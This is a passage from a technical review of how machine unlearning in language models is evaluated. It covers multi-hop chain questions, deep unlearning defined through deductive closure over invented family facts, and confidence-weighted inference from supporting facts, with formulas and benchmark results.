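The two relation words mostly select the kind of answer. "Citizenship", for instance, raises every country's score by about the same amount, so the film's own entry must score the right country higher than the others. It does so because training gives Kubrick's entry high scores for both "Kubrick" and "United States", and gradient descent tends to find solutions in which related entries share a pattern. Training only pushed the film's entry towards "Kubrick", but its score for "United States" rises as well. Unlearning could then lower the film's score for "Kubrick" without changing its score for "United States", though Lin and colleagues didn't test unlearning.

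The shortcut has limits, as accuracy on the two-hop questions declined when the number of relations per subject increased from one to nine. This happened in the one-layer model, standard GPT-2 and newer designs. In larger, fine-tuned language models, correct two-hop answers consistently occurred together with a direct link from subject to answer.

Other work gives a more mixed picture. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B on puzzles that pair a city with the capital of its country, such as Lausanne with Bern, without mentioning the country. For a new city, the model appeared to form a representation of the country first and then use it to find the capital. A small set of its components was mostly responsible for identifying the country. So large models can probably take the intermediate step at least some of the time, but it is hard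 to tell from their layers when they do. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues suggesting that models may identify the middle entity too late to use it. They also cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which the final answer could become readable in the model's layers before the middle entity did.

A model can also learn both facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on symbolic facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples. After long training, the model could answer new chains if the last fact had appeared in two-hop examples. If the last fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy never rose much above chance, even though the model had learned the fact.

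Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the model having to use different layers to recall the same fact, depending on where it comes in the question. For a single question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a chain, the lower layers find the middle entity, so the upper layers have to look up the last fact, which training on single questions never taught them to do. When the researchers sent the model's output through the same layers a second time, so that the same parameters handled both steps, the failures disappeared.

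Failing a chain question doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. Also, a fact that serves both as a direct answer and as the last link of a chain may effectively be stored in two places in the model, so unlearning can damage one and miss the other.

The two-hop step is also surprisingly hard for models of the size that unlearning research uses. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), with about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt stated three people's birth years and three "same year as" relations, then asked for the birth year of someone connected by one of those relations. Guessing would give 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied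 the facts. The models were given the facts in the prompt and didn't have to recall them, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Still, if a model of this size correctly answers nearly all of a benchmark's chain questions, it may well be using shortcuts.

### Chain tests in editing and unlearning

Unlearning researchers took chain questions from knowledge editing. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE in 2023 to test whether editing a fact also changes a model's answers to questions that depend on it. As Choi and colleagues describe it, each item contains one or more edited Wikidata triples, a chain of facts before and after the edit, and questions about the single facts and the chain. One part of MQuAKE uses invented changes and the other uses real updates, such as a new head of government. RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, also tests whether an edit carries over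 to related facts. Results on both benchmarks gave unlearning researchers evidence that a model's answers about one fact can change without its answers about related facts changing too.

For *Breaking Chains*, Choi and colleagues used MQuAKE's original facts without its edits. They unlearned single facts, then asked two- to four-hop questions that depended on them, usually with one forgotten fact per chain. Their main score is the share of questions for which the model ranks the correct answer first. With a forget set of 523 facts, NPO plus retain-set training lowered this score on Llama-3.1-8B from 99.2% to 66.8% for single facts, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% for chains. On the smaller Phi-3.5-Mini, the single-fact score fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while the chain score rose from 81.4% to 88.5%.

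On Llama, two-thirds of the target facts were still there, which accounts for many of the correct chain answers. The rest need another explanation, and it is possible to estimate how many there were. Let k be the share of target facts that the model still gets right when asked directly, and c the share of chains that it gets right. Even if it answered every chain whose target fact it still knew, the remaining c − k must come from the other chains, which make up 1 − k of the total. So among chains whose target fact seems forgotten, the model answers at least

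(c − k) / (1 − k).

For Llama this gives (0.900 − 0.668) / 0.332, or about 70%, and for Phi about 82%. The estimate assumes that the facts are spread evenly over the chains. The retain-set training also probably raised Phi's figure somewhat, since Phi's score on chains with no forgotten fact rose too, from 81.5% to 90.2%. Still, both models seem to answer most chains correctly even when they have apparently forgotten one of the facts involved.

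One example in the paper asks which continent the country of the rugby club Castres Olympique is in. The untreated Llama placed the club in the United Kingdom instead of France, but still correctly answered "Europe" because both countries are on that continent. It therefore didn't need the correct middle fact to answer the question.

A low score on chain questions can also mean that the model has collapsed. When Choi and colleagues ran NPO without retain-set training, Llama's score dropped to 21.8% on chains containing a forgotten fact and to 22.1% on the other chains. Without the second score, the collapse would have looked like successful forgetting. Larger forget sets produced a milder version of the same problem.

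Their remedy, MUNCH, adds a filter around the unlearned model without changing the model further. GPT-4o splits the chain question into single questions, the original model answers them, and the system uses the unlearned model to measure how unlikely each answer is. If any answer is too unlikely, the system declines to respond. Added to NPO with retain-set training, MUNCH cut the chain score on Llama from 90.0% to 7.4%, but also lowered the score on other chains from 95.4% to 86.2%. It requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't erase the knowledge from the parameters.

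### Questions built from the model's own answers

MQuAKE and GONE take their facts from Wikidata. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds its graph from the model's own answers. The researchers start with the person to be forgotten, such as Stephen King, and ask the model, before any unlearning, about his work, relationships, controversies and so on. They use a language model to turn the replies into triples, then question the original model about each new entity, level by level (breadth-first search).

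Such a graph would soon become enormous, so each level may add only a fixed fraction of the number of nodes that the previous level added. With b nodes at the first level and a fraction α, the total after d levels is

b(1 + α + α² + … + α^(d−1)) = b(1 − α^d)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.8, the graphs for the people in RWKU had an average of 57.6 nodes after the first level, 103.7 after the second and 140.5 after the third. Building one graph took between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model, but the same graph can be used to test any number of unlearning methods.

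The model's outputs also determine which names are treated as the same entity, and which facts should disappear along with the person. This makes the graph match the model's stored knowledge more closely, but it also makes the definition of forgetting depend partly on the model being tested. The graph covers about 78% of the probes in RWKU and 66% of those in TOFU. Coverage is likely to be lower for specialised subjects, where, as Shah and colleagues point out, a model has difficulty giving consistent answers.

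Each question follows a path through the graph. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one hop, and "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two. Here the forgotten person is the answer at the end of the path, whereas GONE's film chains start with the forgotten fact. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each kind and intended to use only those that the untreated model answered correctly.

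They tested twelve methods. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO (which trains the model to prefer "I don't know") each came in three versions: alone, with retain-set training, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The others were task vectors, in-context unlearning, and ULD, which trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from the main model's. The table shows the percentage of questions about people in RWKU that the models still answered correctly.

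| Model and method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, in-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, task vector | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of all twelve | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
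| Phi-4-mini, average of all twelve | 23.1 | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Granite-3.2-8B, average of all twelve | 19.8 | 27.2 | 32.7 |

Scores after unlearning rose with each hop for every method on all three models. The rise is even larger relative to Llama's original scores, because the untreated model answered fewer three-hop questions. After unlearning, Llama kept about 20% of its original one-hop score, 28% of its two-hop score and 40% of its three-hop score. Results for TOFU's invented authors were similar, with averages of 20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7%.

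Replacing the intermediate names in two-hop questions with aliases raised the average score from 27.0% to 29.4%, meaning the models still gave slightly more of the answers they should have forgotten. The score rose for every unlearning method, and for the task-vector method it rose from 44.5% to 49.7%.

These results make forgetting look less complete for all the methods, but the ranking of the methods stays much the same. The rank correlation between the new forgetting scores and RWKU's own was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer choosing between methods would therefore often make the same choice with either test, but someone deciding whether a person's data had really gone might reach a different conclusion depending on the test.

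Two results also cast some doubt on the size of the effect. Qian and colleagues found no such gap for the task-vector method on the same Llama model, where it removed slightly more on chains than on single facts. In an additional experiment with the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent scored zero on all the MUSE measures, including the one for knowledge that should remain, yet the same model still got 66% to 84% of the retained facts right on the graph-based questions. These scores are hard to reconcile for one model under ordinary questioning, and Shah and colleagues don't resolve the conflict.

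### Why the chains survive

Shah and colleagues used PatchScopes, a technique for translating a model's internal states into words, to look for an explanation inside the Llama model. They ran a question through the model and recorded its state at the answer position in each of its 32 layers. They then inserted each state into a simple prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives, to see which name it produced.

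For the direct question about the author of *The Shining*, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. For the two-hop question about Jack Torrance, "The Shining" appeared in layers 1 to 11 and "Stephen King" in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model could hardly resolve the direct question, but it still went through both stages of the two-hop question. The proposed explanation is that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model answers direct questions, and misses the later layers, where it completes a chain.

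This explanation fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a model may need separate machinery for the last link, but it remains a hypothesis. Shah and colleagues picked a single case in which unlearning had worked for the direct question and failed for the chain, and they describe their analysis as qualitative. Layers 12 to 32 also include much of the middle of the model, so the two routes may overlap more than the explanation suggests. Liu and colleagues found that the answer can appear before the middle entity, which is another reason not to generalise from one example.

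In the same experiments, Shah and colleagues also prompted the models to solve two-hop questions step by step. Accuracy barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.9%. This is hard to explain simply, because the last step should amount to the direct question, "who wrote *The Shining*?", which the unlearned models usually failed. Accuracy should therefore have fallen towards the one-hop figure of 20.1%. Perhaps the extra context about the book helped the models recall the answer, or they wrote out the steps without using them to reach it.

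A simpler explanation for questions like the one about Jack Torrance is that the model may have learned to link his name to Stephen King's directly, without needing the book's title. The two names must appear near each other in many texts. Each additional hop adds another such clue to the question, which would also help explain why longer chains leak more.

### What a correct chain answer proves

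Whether such a shortcut counts as a failure depends on what the model was supposed to forget. If the target is everything about Stephen King, the model should also have lost the association between Jack Torrance and King, so getting from Torrance to King is a failure however the model does it. Shah and colleagues' results are therefore fairly strong evidence of incomplete forgetting, even if the models did no two-step reasoning.

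If a model has to forget only a single triple, that Kubrick directed *The Shining*, and still connects the film with the United States, it may have kept the director, but it may also have guessed or used a shortcut. The correct answer shows that the model can still get from the film to the country, possibly without recalling Stanley Kubrick.

Testers can make guessing harder by choosing chains whose answer depends more on the middle entity. A director's date of birth is harder to guess than their country, and a wrong director would rarely have the right date. Testers can also ask the same question about films whose director the model never knew. If it names the right country nearly as often for those films, correct answers give very little evidence that it still knows the target fact. Using invented facts prevents most guessing but not shortcuts, since the models that Lin and colleagues trained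 linked the subject directly to the answer without ever seeing the two together.

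## Deducing the forgotten fact from facts that remain

Deep unlearning, as Wu and colleagues defined it in October 2024, fails if the target fact still follows from other facts in the model's answers. They test for it by asking the model about single facts and then working out whether the target follows logically from the ones it still gets right, so the model doesn't have to make the deduction itself.

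### Facts, rules and what follows from them

The definition needs five symbols:

- K is the set of facts that the model can state before unlearning.
- R is a set of logical rules for deriving new facts from others.
- Ω(K, R) is the deductive closure of K. It contains the facts in K plus everything that anyone can derive from them by applying the rules as many times as they like.
- k is the target fact.
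- U is the set of facts in K that the model can no longer state after unlearning.

If k is in U, the model has at least stopped stating the target. Deep unlearning requires more, namely that

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K \ U means the facts in K that the model can still state. When k is in U but this condition fails, the unlearning is superficial.

For the invented family of Camila Flores, Xavier Ross and Wyatt Ross, let K hold four facts:

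- the target, (Camila, child, Wyatt)
- the father fact, (Wyatt, father, Xavier)
- the husband fact, (Camila, husband, Xavier)
- an unrelated fact about somebody's job

One rule matters here:

(A, husband, B) and (C, father, B) → (A, child, C).

In words, if A's husband is B and C's father is also B, then C is A's child. The rule holds in the invented family, but in a real family Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The definition treats every rule as certain and every fact as either known or unknown, a simplification that Wei and colleagues drop.

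The model has to lose either the father fact or the husband fact along with the target, because otherwise the target can be deduced from those two facts using the rule. Wu and colleagues call a set of facts a minimal deep unlearning set, written U*, if losing all of them prevents the target from being deduced and restoring any one of them makes it deducible again. The example has two such sets, the target with the father fact and the target with the husband fact. Losing all three family facts would also prevent the deduction, but that set isn't minimal.

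Recall measures how much of a minimal set the model has lost, using whichever set gives the best score:

recall = max over all U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|.

The vertical bars count the facts in a set. Accuracy measures how many of the other facts survive:

accuracy = |K \ (U* ∪ U)| / |K \ U*|,

where U* is the minimal set that gave the recall score. A method therefore pays no penalty for the supporting facts it had to remove, only for facts outside the chosen set.

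| Facts the model has lost | Recall | Accuracy | Is the target still available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1/2 | 1 | Yes, by deduction |
| Husband fact only | 1/2 | 1 | Yes, the model states it |
| Target and father fact | 1 | 1 | No |
| All three family facts | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| All four facts | 1 | 0 | No |

As the last row shows, a model that has collapsed completely gets full marks for recall, so recall means little without accuracy. Another weakness of recall is that it gives the target no more weight than any other fact in the set. In the second row, a model that has lost only the husband fact, and still states outright that Camila's child is Wyatt, gets the same recall and accuracy as a model that has lost only the target.

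Recall also gives partial credit, which the definition does not allow. The target is impossible to deduce if and only if U contains a whole minimal set, which means a recall of 1. Any lower recall, even 0.9, is strictly a failure.

A slightly larger family makes this clearer. Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and that R has a second rule: if A's husband is B and B's child is C, then C's father is B. Now losing the target and the father fact no longer works. Anyone can rebuild the father fact from the husband fact and the new one, then rebuild the target from that. The minimal sets are now

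- the target and the husband fact
- the target, the father fact and the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt.

If a model has forgotten the target and the father fact, it has forgotten two of the three facts in the larger set. It scores 2/3 for recall and 1 for accuracy, but the target can still be deduced in only two steps.

The same example shows how a request to forget one fact can grow into a request to forget many. If a supporting fact can be deduced from other facts, removing it achieves nothing unless at least one of them is removed too, and those facts may also be deducible from others.

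### Why the exact score is hard to compute

To find the best score, a tester has to consider every minimal set, and there can be many. Suppose ten separate pairs of facts each imply the target. To block all ten deductions, the model must forget one fact from each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 minimal sets, each made up of the target and ten other facts.

Exact recall is hard to compute when the pairs overlap. Each supporting fact can be drawn as a point, with a line between two points if those two facts together imply the target. To block every deduction, the model has to lose at least one end of every line. Finding the smallest collection of points that touches every line is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If a model has lost only the target, it has lost exactly one fact from every minimal set, and its recall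 is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set. A method that always computed exact recall quickly would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

Wu and colleagues therefore sample minimal sets at random. Each run has two stages.

1. Generate. Start with a removal list that contains only the target. Look at every way of deriving it within the deductive closure. If none of the facts used in a derivation is already on the list, pick one of them at random and add it. Then do the same for each fact that has joined the list, until every derivation of every listed fact is blocked. Finally, drop any fact that was never in K, because the model can't lose a fact that it only implied.
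2. Prune. The random choices may have put more on the list than necessary. Put facts back one at a time, and leave each one back if the target still doesn't follow. Stop when putting back any remaining fact would make the target deducible.

In the four-fact family, the first stage starts with the target, finds its only derivation, and adds either the father fact or the husband fact to the list. Neither can be derived without facts already on the list, so the stage ends and the second stage has nothing to prune. Another run may add the other fact. Wu and colleagues prove that every set produced this way is minimal, but the procedure isn't guaranteed to find every minimal set.

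On the paper's own invented data, the procedure found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Any set it misses can only lower the measured recall, because the true score is the maximum over all minimal sets. The published recall figures may therefore somewhat understate how well the methods perform, though it's hard to say by how much.

### An invented family of 100 people

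The data for the first version of the benchmark, called EDU-RELAT, describe 100 invented people through 400 facts about family relationships and 300 biographical facts (a birth year, a birthplace and a job for each person), along with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the details plausible. A child's birth year depends on the mother's, most children are born in the same US state as their parents, and a person's job comes from a list for the right decade. Children usually take their father's surname, so surnames give a reader clues to family ties. The definition ignores these clues if no rule covers them.

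They fine-tuned GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on question-answer pairs about these facts. Training continued until the models had memorised everything, so K is known from the start. They then chose five target facts for each of 11 family relationships, 55 in total, and unlearned each one separately, starting from the fine-tuned model.

Three of the four methods were gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method. The fourth, Who's Harry Potter, takes its name from a 2023 attempt to make a model forget the novels. As Wu and colleagues implement it, it first trains a copy of the model on the target until the copy overfits, then picks each next word according to

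P_original − α · max(P_overfit − P_original, 0).

Here P_original and P_overfit are the probabilities that the two models give a word, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Words that the extra training made more likely become less likely, and all other words keep their original scores.

Every method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of gradient ascent steps or the size of α. Wu and colleagues tried several values for each target and measured recall and accuracy at each value. They then took the accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8 and the recall while accuracy was still at least 0.8, and averaged each over the 55 targets.

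This procedure helps the methods by using recall to choose the best strength for each target, which someone handling a real deletion request couldn't do without a full list of facts and rules. It also hurts them, because gradient ascent on the Llama models ran for only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and a better compromise could easily lie between two of those values.

### No method reached 0.8 on both measures

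The table gives the average accuracy that remained once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The best result is 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b. Its average recall while accuracy was at least 0.8 was 0.75. On the same model, NPO scored 0.70 and the task-vector method 0.58. On Llama3-8b, gradient ascent scored 0.73, NPO 0.44 and the task-vector method 0.48.

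Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b missed the target region by only a few hundredths. The cutoff of 0.8 is arbitrary, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is lenient, because the damage comes from forgetting a single fact. Real requests would usually involve more than one. With about 700 facts in the data, an accuracy of 0.77 means that the model lost roughly 160 facts it should have kept.

The averages support the conclusion that no method worked reliably across the 55 targets without also making the model forget many other facts. They don't quite support the stronger claim by Wu and colleagues that no method succeeds in deeply unlearning even a single fact. An average recall of 0.75 is compatible with a recall of 1 on many of the targets and low scores on the rest.

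Who's Harry Potter did much worse than the others because its formula penalises only words that became likelier when the copy overfitted on the target. Raising α strengthens that penalty but doesn't extend it to other words, so the method can't suppress the right answer about a supporting fact if that answer didn't become likelier. Wu and colleagues raised α as far as 10^8, and recall still plateaued at a low level. The method may work as its designers intended on a whole series of novels, where the overfitted copy covers a lot of text, but a single sentence provides very little text to overfit on.

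Superficial unlearning was much easier. When Wu and colleagues required only that the model lose the target itself, gradient ascent achieved this without a significant loss of accuracy. The resulting model would have passed a sentence-level test that also checked for damage. Deep unlearning of one fact in EDU-RELAT can require removing more than ten facts, and a model that has lost only the target then gets a recall below 0.1.

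At a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts on both Llama models but only about 60% of the family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the family facts being closer to the target, which is always a family fact. That seems likely, and it is a problem for the methods. They have to remove certain family facts and keep others that look almost the same, but they train only on the one sentence about the target. That sentence doesn't indicate that the model should lose the husband fact but keep a fact about some other marriage. When gradient ascent does reach a high recall, it may do so mostly by damaging family facts in general.

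None of the four methods had a retain term. Adding one would probably raise accuracy, but it might also protect the supporting facts, as with NEDS.

### Larger models and a newer version of the benchmark

Wu and colleagues report that gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method do better on the two Llama models than on the two small ones. They suggest that larger models better capture the relations between facts, so removing one fact also weakens the facts it could be deduced from.

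The paper's figures only partly support the trend. For accuracy at high recall, all three methods score higher on the Llama models than on GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5. For recall at high accuracy, the task-vector method scored 0.61 on GPT2-XL and 0.49 on Phi-1.5, against 0.58 on Llama2-7b and 0.48 on Llama3-8b, so it showed no gain from size. Results on Llama3-8b are also no better overall than those on the slightly smaller Llama2-7b. The four models come from three families and differ in training data as much as in size, so it's hard to say what causes the improvement. The proposed explanation also fits poorly with the evidence that models often store a fact and its reverse separately.

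A later version of the paper renames the invented data Eval-DU and adds real facts from MQuAKE. Each MQuAKE case needs a single deduction, while those in Eval-DU can need several. The later version also adds a third score, Success-DU, which measures unlearning alongside recall. A separate measure of success makes sense because a model can have a recall of 0.8 even if anyone can still deduce the target from it. As in 2024, the overall finding is that the methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too many unrelated facts.

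Families are probably close to a worst case for this test. The most common relationships in EDU-RELAT are child, father and mother, and these largely restate one another, because "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "Wyatt's mother is Camila" describe the same link. Many facts can be deduced from far fewer others. A director's exact date of birth, for example, hardly follows from anything except another statement of the date or of the director's age on a given day. The results therefore give a good idea of what happens when facts overlap heavily, but they are a poor guide to how often a fact could still be deduced after a typical request to forget it.

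### Is deduction a failure of unlearning?

The test assumes that the target shouldn't be deducible from the facts an unlearned model retains, but the retraining standard doesn't require this. If an engineer deletes the one sentence that names Camila's child and retrains the model, it still learns the husband fact and the father fact. Here U contains only the target, so recall is 1/2 and accuracy is 1.

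The retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal, scores like a superficially unlearned one and fails the test for deep unlearning whenever the target can be deduced from facts that remain. A model that passes the test has lost something the retrained model knows, and a strict comparison between the two would count that loss as damage. For such a target, no model can both pass the test and match the retrained model.

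Someone could reasonably say, then, that the deduction is ordinary reasoning from information the operator was entitled to use. If a person forgets a conversation where they heard that Wyatt is Camila's son, and later works out the relationship from two other things they know, most people would still say the person had forgotten the conversation.

Work on classifiers supports the same conclusion. Yoo, Han and colleagues compared original models with retrained ones and found that most of the changed predictions were for examples near the boundary between two classes. The remaining data were presumably enough to determine the other predictions. Their method, PeriUn, unlearns only the examples near the boundary, which they argue imitates retraining with less disruption. So if the aim is to match a retrained model, it can be right to leave a large part of the requested data untouched. A fact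 with strong independent support is a bit like an example far from the boundary, although a classifier generalises from similar examples and doesn't apply explicit rules.

The conflict depends on what goes into the forget set. If the engineer deletes the sentences for both the target and the husband fact and then retrains, the resulting model has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 1, so it passes. Deep unlearning amounts to applying the retraining standard to a larger forget set that includes a minimal set for the target. Both sides could agree on how to test whether a model has forgotten a given set of sentences and still disagree about which sentences to include.

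The disagreement therefore matters most when the request concerns a single triple. If Camila asks the operator to delete everything about her, the request covers both the target and the fact about her husband, and a model retrained without either has nothing from which to deduce who her child is. Benchmarks that test forgetting of whole people, such as TOFU and RWKU, come closer to this case. In EDU-RELAT, each target is a single fact, so a gap between the two standards is most likely there.

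The reason for removing a fact determines what the operator should delete. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should classify methods by the intention behind them, whereas earlier surveys tended to focus on technique. Qian and colleagues similarly separate deep unlearning from two other goals. Faithful unlearning removes a fact and its closely connected variants but leaves irrelevant knowledge alone. Their own goal, leak-resistant unlearning, requires that the fact can't be recovered through varied questions or deliberate attempts to extract it. A method can succeed at one of these goals and fail at another without anyone having made a mistake.

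Deduction seems mostly irrelevant to copyright. Copyright protects the wording of a book but not the bare facts in it, so a model that deduces a plot point from reviews hasn't copied the novel.

Privacy requests are harder to satisfy. Retraining without a particular document is enough if Camila objects to an operator having used it, but not if she wants to keep strangers from learning that she has a child, since a deduced answer reveals just as much. Removing the father fact as well would block the deduction, but that fact is about Wyatt and Xavier, who may want the model to keep it or may never have heard of the request. Removing the husband fact instead avoids involving Wyatt but still affects Xavier. The definition treats the two minimal sets as equally good.

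The case for deep unlearning is strongest for dangerous knowledge. A model that no longer gives a key step in making a biological weapon, but still gives everything needed to work it out, is hardly safer. Qian and colleagues treat this kind of entanglement between facts as a real route for leaks, and cite a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues for the point that unlearned knowledge can come back through it. But the supporting facts may be ordinary biology that the model is supposed to teach students, so removing them could make it much less accurate.

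Even in that case, deep unlearning protects only against people who know nothing relevant themselves. Write P for the facts that the user already has. The target stays out of reach only if

k ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ P, R).

Wu and colleagues' definition covers the case where P is empty. Suppose a model gets a perfect score by losing the target and the father fact. A user who knows that Xavier is Wyatt's father can still deduce the target by asking the model who Camila's husband is. To stop a user who knows either supporting fact from doing this, the model would have to lose both, and losing one of them would be scored as unnecessary damage. P is large for many targets because much of the information in a model is also easy to find by searching.

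The choice of standard also changes how the EDU-RELAT results look. A model retrained without one target sentence would have a recall of 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set, which is at most 1/2 for any target with independent support and well below that for targets with many independent supports. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b had an average recall of 0.75 while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. That is too little forgetting if the aim is to keep the target from anyone who questions the model, but probably too much compared with a retrained model.

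## Inference from supporting facts the model only partly believes

The test for EDU-RELAT can find a deduction only if someone has written a rule for it, and a lot of everyday inference has no such rule. Suppose a model no longer states who directed *The Shining* but still states that Stanley Kubrick produced the film and co-wrote its screenplay. Those two facts don't imply that he directed it, since many people write and produce films that somebody else directs, but they do make him the obvious guess.

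Wei and colleagues use the example of a company's chief executive. A model that has forgotten who holds the job may still connect that person with overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing executive decisions, which are clues of different strengths. An athlete who plays for a club probably lives in the club's city, but a tester who includes that as a rule will produce many false facts about players who commute, while leaving it out makes the test miss a real leak.

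Rules also need every supporting fact to be either known or unknown, but a model may give one fact a probability of 95% and another 55%. The framework that Wei and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 addresses both problems by attaching a confidence score to each fact, then using a second language model to judge how strongly the facts together point to the target.

In their notation a fact has four parts, (s, r, o, u), where s is the head, r the relation, o the tail and u the confidence. For a target e, let G_e be the supporting subgraph taken from the model after unlearning, and let f(G_e, e) be a judge's rating of how well someone could infer e from it. Unlearning succeeds at level γ if

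f(G_e, e) ≤ γ.

The rule-based test is the special case where f is 1 if the target follows from the rules and 0 otherwise, and where γ is 0.

### From answers to confidence scores

To find out whether a model holds a fact, the tester names two entities and a relation, asks whether the relation is correct, and offers the answers Yes, No and Unknown. Wei and colleagues first asked the model to pick all the suitable relations from a list, but it often picked false ones. Offering "Unknown" made the models more accurate. GPT-4 wrote a pool of question templates, and the researchers kept the one that did best on 740 test triples, ten true and ten false for each of 37 relations.

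Asking a model to state its confidence as a number proved unreliable, so the method uses the probabilities the model gives to the three answers. These probabilities also need correcting. Llama-3-8B was badly underconfident, meaning it was right far more often than its probabilities implied. Temperature scaling corrects this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The aim is to choose T so that answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

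The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.475 to 0.031 on Llama and from 0.083 to 0.067 on Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are for the models before unlearning. Unlearning changes the probabilities, so the same temperature may not suit a model afterwards.

The three probabilities then go into a single number, the entropy:

H = −(p_yes log₂ p_yes + p_no log₂ p_no + p_unknown log₂ p_unknown).

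The entropy H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. A triple enters the subgraph if Yes is the most likely answer and H is at most 1. For example, if Yes has probability 0.8 and the other two answers have 0.1 each, H is 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.332, or about 0.92, so the triple enters.

| Yes | No | Unknown | Entropy | In the subgraph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
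| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.16 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.97 | Yes |

In the last two rows, the filter rejects a triple when the model gives Yes 70% but admits one when the model gives Yes 60%, even though the model is surer of the first. The reason is that entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers, not how much of it goes to Yes. A triple always passes if Yes has more than about 77% and never passes if Yes has less than 50%. In between, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two answers. A simple cutoff on the probability of Yes would avoid the problem.

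### Building the supporting subgraph

A language model has no list of the entities it knows about, and nobody could ask about every possible pair. Wei and colleagues take their candidates from YAGO3-10, which has 123,182 entities, and search in four steps:

1. Take every entity within three links of the target's head in YAGO3-10. Ask the model about each possible relation between the head and that entity, and keep the triples that pass the filter.
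2. Repeat this from each entity just reached, using the entities within three links of it.
3. Ask whether the head, or any entity reached so far, has a relation to the target's tail.
4. Throw away every triple that isn't on a path from head to tail.

The resulting paths have at most three triples. YAGO3-10 supplies only the names of entities and relations, and the model's answers determine which triples go into the subgraph. One step can therefore join two entities that are three links apart in YAGO3-10, which helps when YAGO3-10 is missing a link. Building a subgraph took about 20 seconds per target.

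Some triples are false because nobody checks them for accuracy. For example, the search linked the American politician Benjamin Butler to the Greenback Party, a nineteenth-century movement, through the city of Portsmouth and then a company called Grassroots Campaigns Inc. Wei and colleagues tell the judge to treat every triple as true. That makes some sense, since a person questioning the model may not be able to tell which answers are wrong, but false triples can also suggest a way to infer the target that no sensible person would use.

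Step 3 also queries the head and tail directly, so the subgraph will contain the target itself if the model still affirms it, along with any near-synonyms, such as "works at" for "plays for". Wang and colleagues leave the target out of its own supporting evidence in their later work on DUMIC.

### The judge and the effectiveness score

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the triples with their entropies and rates from 0 to 5 how well the target can be inferred from them without outside knowledge. In its instructions, 0 means no logical path, 5 means strong support, and 3 or more counts as a reasonable inference. The instructions also distinguish direct paths, where one triple with the same or a similar relation joins head and tail, from support paths, which go through other entities.

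The prompt includes a worked example for each score. The claim that Rome is in Europe gets 5 if the subgraph contains two triples: Rome is the capital of Italy (entropy 0.08) and Italy is in Europe (0.12). The claim that Einstein lived in the United States gets 3. It depends on three triples: he worked at Princeton (0.55), Princeton is in New Jersey (0.30), and New Jersey is in the United States (0.25). The first of these is uncertain.

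Wei and colleagues compare the rating before unlearning with the rating afterwards:

effectiveness = average over targets of (rating before − rating after) / rating before.

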